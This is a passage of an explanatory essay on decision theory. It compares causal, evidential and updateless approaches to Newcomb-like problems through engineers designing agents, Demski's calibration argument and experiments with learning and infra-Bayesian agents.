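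UDT avoids this conflict by assigning utilities to the whole course of events, regardless of which person in it the agent is. Dai notes that humans seem to care about who they are, and he doesn't know how the theory should accommodate this. A better prior wouldn't help, because the woman in room 1 can agree with her earlier self about every probability and still ask why she should give up $100 for someone else.

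## What changes when the agent is designed rather than advised?

The woman in room 1 can agree with all her earlier beliefs and still want the $100 for herself. An engineer who builds two identical machines for the two rooms has no such conflict. She wants the pair to bring in as much money as possible, so she programs each machine to send the $1,000 if it is in room 1. She chooses this procedure before either machine has any information about which room it is in.

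Some people think that much of the argument between CDT and updateless theories comes from confusing her task with the woman's.

### Standards and procedures

Ben Garfinkel distinguished a standard of rationality from a decision procedure in 2019, in the comments on *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. He uses "R_CDT" for the standard that a decision is rational only if it can be expected to cause the largest increase in value. "P_CDT" is a procedure that always selects the acts R_CDT counts as rational.

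Someone who accepts R_CDT may still refuse to build a machine that runs P_CDT. Suppose an engineer is building a machine to face Newcomb's problem, and a 99% accurate predictor will examine the finished machine, so her design will influence the prediction. A one-boxing machine will earn far more on average, so by R_CDT she should build one. By the same standard, the machine will choose irrationally, because the money will already be in place when it chooses. Garfinkel sees no contradiction here. A utilitarian can likewise believe that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness and that people shouldn't make decisions by calculating happiness.

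Under the updateless standard, which Garfinkel calls R_UDT, an act is rational only if it comes from the procedure that would produce the most expected value over an agent's lifetime. By both standards, the engineer should build a one-boxer, even if the boxes will be transparent. He therefore suspects that engineers don't need to know which standard is true. MacAskill's proposal to assess acts and dispositions separately also lets a two-boxer approve of one-boxing machines.

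This agreement depends on when the engineer makes her decision. If the predictor made his forecast by studying her before she started work, her design can't influence it, and by R_CDT she should build a two-boxer. The agreement also depends on how much she controls. Garfinkel imagines an engineer building twin machines to face each other in a prisoner's dilemma. With the prison sentences used earlier, the twins serve two years between them if both stay silent and ten if both confess, so by R_CDT an engineer who cares about both should build them to stay silent. But suppose one of the twins already exists, cares only about its own sentence, and can rewrite its own program. Rewriting itself to stay silent wouldn't change the other twin, and would add one year to its sentence if the other stays silent and three if the other confesses, so by R_CDT it should make sure that it will confess.

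A defender of FDT in the same discussion denies that there are two questions. On this view, the same things make a decision good in a brain or a computer, and it counts against CDT that its followers would choose to stop following it. The procedure they would switch to, nicknamed "son-of-CDT", oddly takes account of correlations with other agents that arise after the switch, but not of earlier ones. A woman who adopted it at 20 might cooperate with her friends because they all came to think alike the next summer, but not because they grew up together. Garfinkel doubts that she would count even the later correlations, since changing herself doesn't change her friends.

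Garfinkel also points out that the argument against R_CDT needs another premise. Followers of CDT would do better with another procedure, but this shows that R_CDT is false only if a true standard never recommends adopting a procedure that violates it. He finds this premise less plausible than the principle that it is irrational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse. The two conflict because the procedure most worth adopting sometimes requires making things worse later. Another participant replied that people's intuitions may not be precise enough to favor Garfinkel's principle. "A rational person would not make a decision that definitely makes things worse" sounds about as plausible, but it concerns what kind of person to be, so it also conflicts with adopting the procedure that does best. This reply weakens Garfinkel's case for R_CDT but doesn't establish the missing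 premise.

An engineer has a more practical reason to care whether a procedure recommends itself, because a machine that can rewrite its own program may replace the procedure she installs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent's properties "tile" when the agent maintains them over time, and they sketch basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory. P_CDT would not tile in a machine that expected a predictor to examine it, because the machine would first rewrite itself as a one-boxer.

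### Acts, policies and agents

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AI agents, divides theories of rationality into three kinds.

| Kind of theory | What it ranks | What the agent's surroundings can respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Action theory | Acts | What the agent does |
| Policy theory | Plans | What the agent does and what it would do |
| Agent theory | Things one could build | Anything about the agent, including its hardware |

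CDT is an action theory, and FDT is a policy theory. EDT can be either, depending on whether the agent evaluates its next act or its whole plan. Demski and Garrabrant find that traditional models assume an agent is cleanly separated from its environment and acts on it from outside. Agent theory drops this assumption, but nobody has a general agent theory. Wyeth notes that the best thing to build might not be intelligent, and might be a boat if a flood is coming.

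Wyeth thinks this makes the debate between CDT and EDT look silly, because each theory simplifies reality to a different degree. He would take one box himself, but only because he thinks there is about an even chance that he is the predictor's simulation. If he knew he wasn't, he would take both. He would design an agent to take one box if it were going to live in a world full of such predictors.

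The classification explains why these three answers are consistent. It is less helpful to someone standing in front of the boxes, who has to decide whether she is choosing an act or a policy. Wyeth questions whether humans can choose their policies at all.

### Programs that others can run

Predictors in philosophical examples usually rely on psychology or brain scans. A program's choice is much easier to predict, because someone can copy the program, read its code, or run it before it makes the real choice. If the program is deterministic and the predictor runs it on exactly the input it will later receive, it will return the same output both times, so the prediction can't be wrong.

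In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett argues that copies and predictors matter mostly to AI systems, although the same principles of rationality apply to humans. For agents whose source code others can see and exploit, Barnett proposes a version of causal decision theory that evaluates policies.

Such prediction has practical limits. A program that can tell a trial run from the real choice can behave differently in each. If it uses random numbers the predictor can't obtain, he can learn only how likely each act is. Wyeth suspects that FDT has few applications outside simple programs that people can copy exactly, since the link between two complex neural networks probably weakens quickly once they differ.

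Barnett also notes that an engineer deciding what to build can ignore a problem that no AI system would ever face, but a philosopher's theory of ideal rationality still has to cover it.

### Demski's decision problems

Demski thinks philosophers should also ask how an agent could come to face a problem, and he uses this question to argue that CDT and updateless theories are real rivals. On the usual view, a decision problem consists of an agent's beliefs and desires at one moment, together with the acts open to her. Demski calls this a decision point. He defines a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns an outcome, possibly with some randomness. The function can call the procedure at several decision points but can't inspect its code, so the outcome depends only on what the procedure would choose, much as in Yudkowsky and Soares's fair problems.

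Transparent Newcomb, with a 99% accurate predictor, looks like this:

```
forecast = procedure("the box is full")

if forecast is "one box":   fill the box with probability 0.99
if forecast is "both":      fill the box with probability 0.01

choice = procedure(what is really in the box)
pay out according to the box and the choice
```

We can insert any procedure and calculate the result, which gives the averages worked out earlier for the four plans.

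The Smoking Lesion, the earlier case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, is different. Suppose 20% of people have the lesion, including 80% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers. As before, CDT favors smoking and EDT seems to favor abstaining, because smoking would raise someone's probability of having the lesion from 5% to 80%.

But if everyone in the problem follows CDT and enjoys smoking, they all smoke, with or without the lesion. Then only 20% of smokers have it, and anyone who believes the figure of 80% is mistaken. If everyone follows EDT and believes the original figures, they all abstain, and 20% of the abstainers have the lesion instead of 5%. If a few of them smoked by accident, 20% of those few would have it too. Followers of EDT who learned this would no longer see smoking as bad news, and would smoke. (This assumes that the lesion doesn't change the beliefs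 and desires they choose from. If it does, the tickle defense applies.)

A problem is calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it gives the agent are accurate when she follows that procedure. Demski thinks it is unfair to criticize a procedure for its results in a problem that isn't calibrated for it, since the agent had false information. The Smoking Lesion, as people usually describe it, is therefore a poor test of CDT.

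Lewis's reply to the tickle defense applies here too, since someone who doesn't know herself well could wrongly believe that the 80% figure applies to her. Demski replies that an engineer doesn't put flaws in a design on purpose, and that even agents who can't observe their own motives should learn from their past behavior. He grants that real agents are often badly mistaken and that learning doesn't always correct them. He would give up calibration only if he could replace it with a realistic account of what agents can learn.

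### Two kinds of calibration

Demski offers two definitions of calibration, and they support different theories.

- Observation calibration: after she observes x, the agent's probability for any claim equals its true probability given x.
- Subjective-state calibration: when she has a certain set of beliefs, her probability for any claim equals its true probability given that someone consults her procedure with those beliefs.

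Transparent Newcomb meets the first condition for every procedure, because an agent who sees that the box is full is correctly certain that it is. Followers of CDT and EDT have accurate beliefs and still average only $11,000, so bad information doesn't explain their poor results.

The second condition also counts the times when a predictor consults the procedure to make his forecast. If the agent is a two-boxer, the predictor consults her procedure on every run and gives it the belief that the box is full, but the box ends up full on only 1% of runs. An agent who is certain that the box is full is therefore badly calibrated. To fix this, she must believe only that the box appears full and allow that she may be part of the forecast.

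Even a follower of CDT may then leave the $1,000 behind. If she is in the forecast, leaving it raises the real agent's chance of getting the million from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000. If she isn't, leaving it costs her $1,000. As long as she cares about the real agent's money, she should leave the $1,000 if she thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that she is in the forecast.

Updateless agents do better than others if we require only observation calibration, but they may lose this advantage if we require the other kind of calibration. Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, but he could imagine deciding that both kinds cover the same ones. His case against reconciling the theories is therefore less secure than it first appears.

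The case also assumes that we should judge procedures by their average results. A two-boxer can accept everything Demski says about calibration and conclude only that he has found a good way to rank procedures. Critics also object that a person who reasons this way must see herself as a procedure that operates in several places, not just as the individual looking at the money. That is a substantial claim about what she is, and she can understand Demski's definitions without accepting it.

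Demski acknowledges another drawback of updateless choice. CDT and EDT need only the information in the decision point, which for CDT includes causal information. An updateless agent also needs a prior, which a decision problem in Demski's sense doesn't provide. Each problem that meets the first condition has a best updateless procedure, but no single procedure is best for all of them.

### Advice that sets an agent against herself

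Demski also argues that an agent is more than a series of separate decisions. The agent's decisions normally share a purpose, so good advice shouldn't set them against one another.

Suppose someone hires an adviser to apply CDT to each of her decisions. Before the predictor examines her, he recommends paying up to $979,000 to bind herself to taking one box. After the examination, he recommends paying up to $1,000 to escape the binding. Each recommendation is correct by R_CDT, but if she followed both, she would pay twice and end up unbound, as she was at the start. We can describe the conflict by saying that the first recommendation concerns policies and the second concerns acts, but that doesn't show her how to resolve it.

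A defender of CDT can reply that the two recommendations differ because the agent can influence the forecast only before the examination. But the agent's desires haven't changed, and we can reasonably expect a theory of rational agency to explain why she should work against herself.

Demski suggests that someone in Counterfactual Mugging may refuse to pay because she wants money only in the real world, so he doesn't conclude that every agent must be updateless. Before the toss, she doesn't know which possible world is real, so she is uncertain about what she values until she sees the coin. On this view, an agent who updates on everything treats every fact as information about what matters, just as the AI system in Demski's geometric proposal treats the discovery that humans value puppies. A fully updateless agent knows from the start what she values. Demski says he hasn't fully worked out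 this idea. It would allow the woman in room 1 to take the $100 without being irrational, but it would also mean that we couldn't decide whether to be updateless from the demand for a shared purpose alone.

### What learning agents do

Engineers often let a machine learn what to do instead of programming its choices directly. One common design, the value-based learner, estimates the average reward from each act. It usually takes the act with the highest estimate and occasionally tries others.

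James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse (2021) studied such learners in settings where rewards can depend on the learner's policy as well as its acts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their finding that these learners can settle only on ratifiable policies and may never reach the best policy. A policy is ratifiable if its acts still look best when the learner assumes it is following that policy.

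The version of Newcomb's problem that Aryal and colleagues use shows why this matters. The clear box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The learner takes one box with probability p, and the predictor reads p from its program. If his accuracy is α, he forecasts one-boxing with this probability:

p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

With an accuracy of 90%, the average rewards are as follows.

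| Learner takes one box | Forecast is one box | Reward from one box | Reward from both | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 86% | $8.60 | $9.60 | $8.65 |
| 50% of the time | 50% | $5.00 | $6.00 | $5.50 |
| 5% of the time | 14% | $1.40 | $2.40 | $2.35 |

In every row, taking both boxes pays $1 more, so a learner that compares acts moves toward two-boxing. As it does, the rewards for both acts fall. Only two-boxing is ratifiable, even though one-boxing pays far more on average.

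The same value-based learner will come to prefer one box if the predictor instead foresees each individual act with 90% accuracy, for example because he usually has access to the learner's random numbers. One-boxing then earns $9 on average, and two-boxing earns $2. The learner doesn't model causation, and its behavior depends on what the predictor can see, so the earlier result doesn't show that value-based learners naturally follow CDT.

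A learner may also never settle on one choice. Suppose that in Death in Damascus, Death always knows which city the learner currently rates higher. The learner goes there and loses, lowers its estimate for that city, and eventually switches to the other, where Death is again waiting. It would survive half the time if it chose by a coin toss that Death couldn't predict.

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares policies using infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses may all leave out part of the truth. When the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several hypotheses, it keeps them all and judges each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of them. The theory's update rule also includes the value of possibilities that an observation has ruled out, to preserve dynamic consistency.

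In Newcomb's problem, the agent compares different probabilities of taking one box and picks the one with the highest expected reward. If the predictor's accuracy is α, always taking one box earns 10α on average and always taking both earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better when the accuracy is above 55%. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that level and both below it. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policy in versions of Death in Damascus, including some where the agent has to randomize.

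The result shows that the program works, but the agent didn't learn to take one box. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing left to learn. Considering the worst case also seems to make no difference to its choices, since the agent has no uncertainty about how the problem works. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer that compared policies using the same information would make the same choices.

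Aryal and colleagues say that their agent takes one box "for the correct reason", unlike a follower of EDT. Their simulation can't support this claim, because it measures only rewards, and two-boxers already accept that predictable one-boxers earn more. An engineer can use experiments like this to learn what a procedure will earn against a given predictor, but she needs a standard of rationality before she can say which choice was rational.

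Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues shows how much an engineer's decision depends on where the machine will work. The agent repeatedly picks one of two levers, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 70% and 30%. In risky worlds, picking the 70% lever also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. They compared their agent with a Bayesian one, which assigns a probability to the world being risky and picks the lever with the higher expected reward. They measured regret, which is how much less an agent earns than one that knows which world it is in.

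| Worlds that are risky | Bayesian agent's estimate | Bayesian agent's median regret | Infra-Bayesian agent's median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The cautious agent does much better than the Bayesian agent when the Bayesian agent wrongly expects safety, but much worse when the world is safe and the Bayesian agent knows that it probably is.
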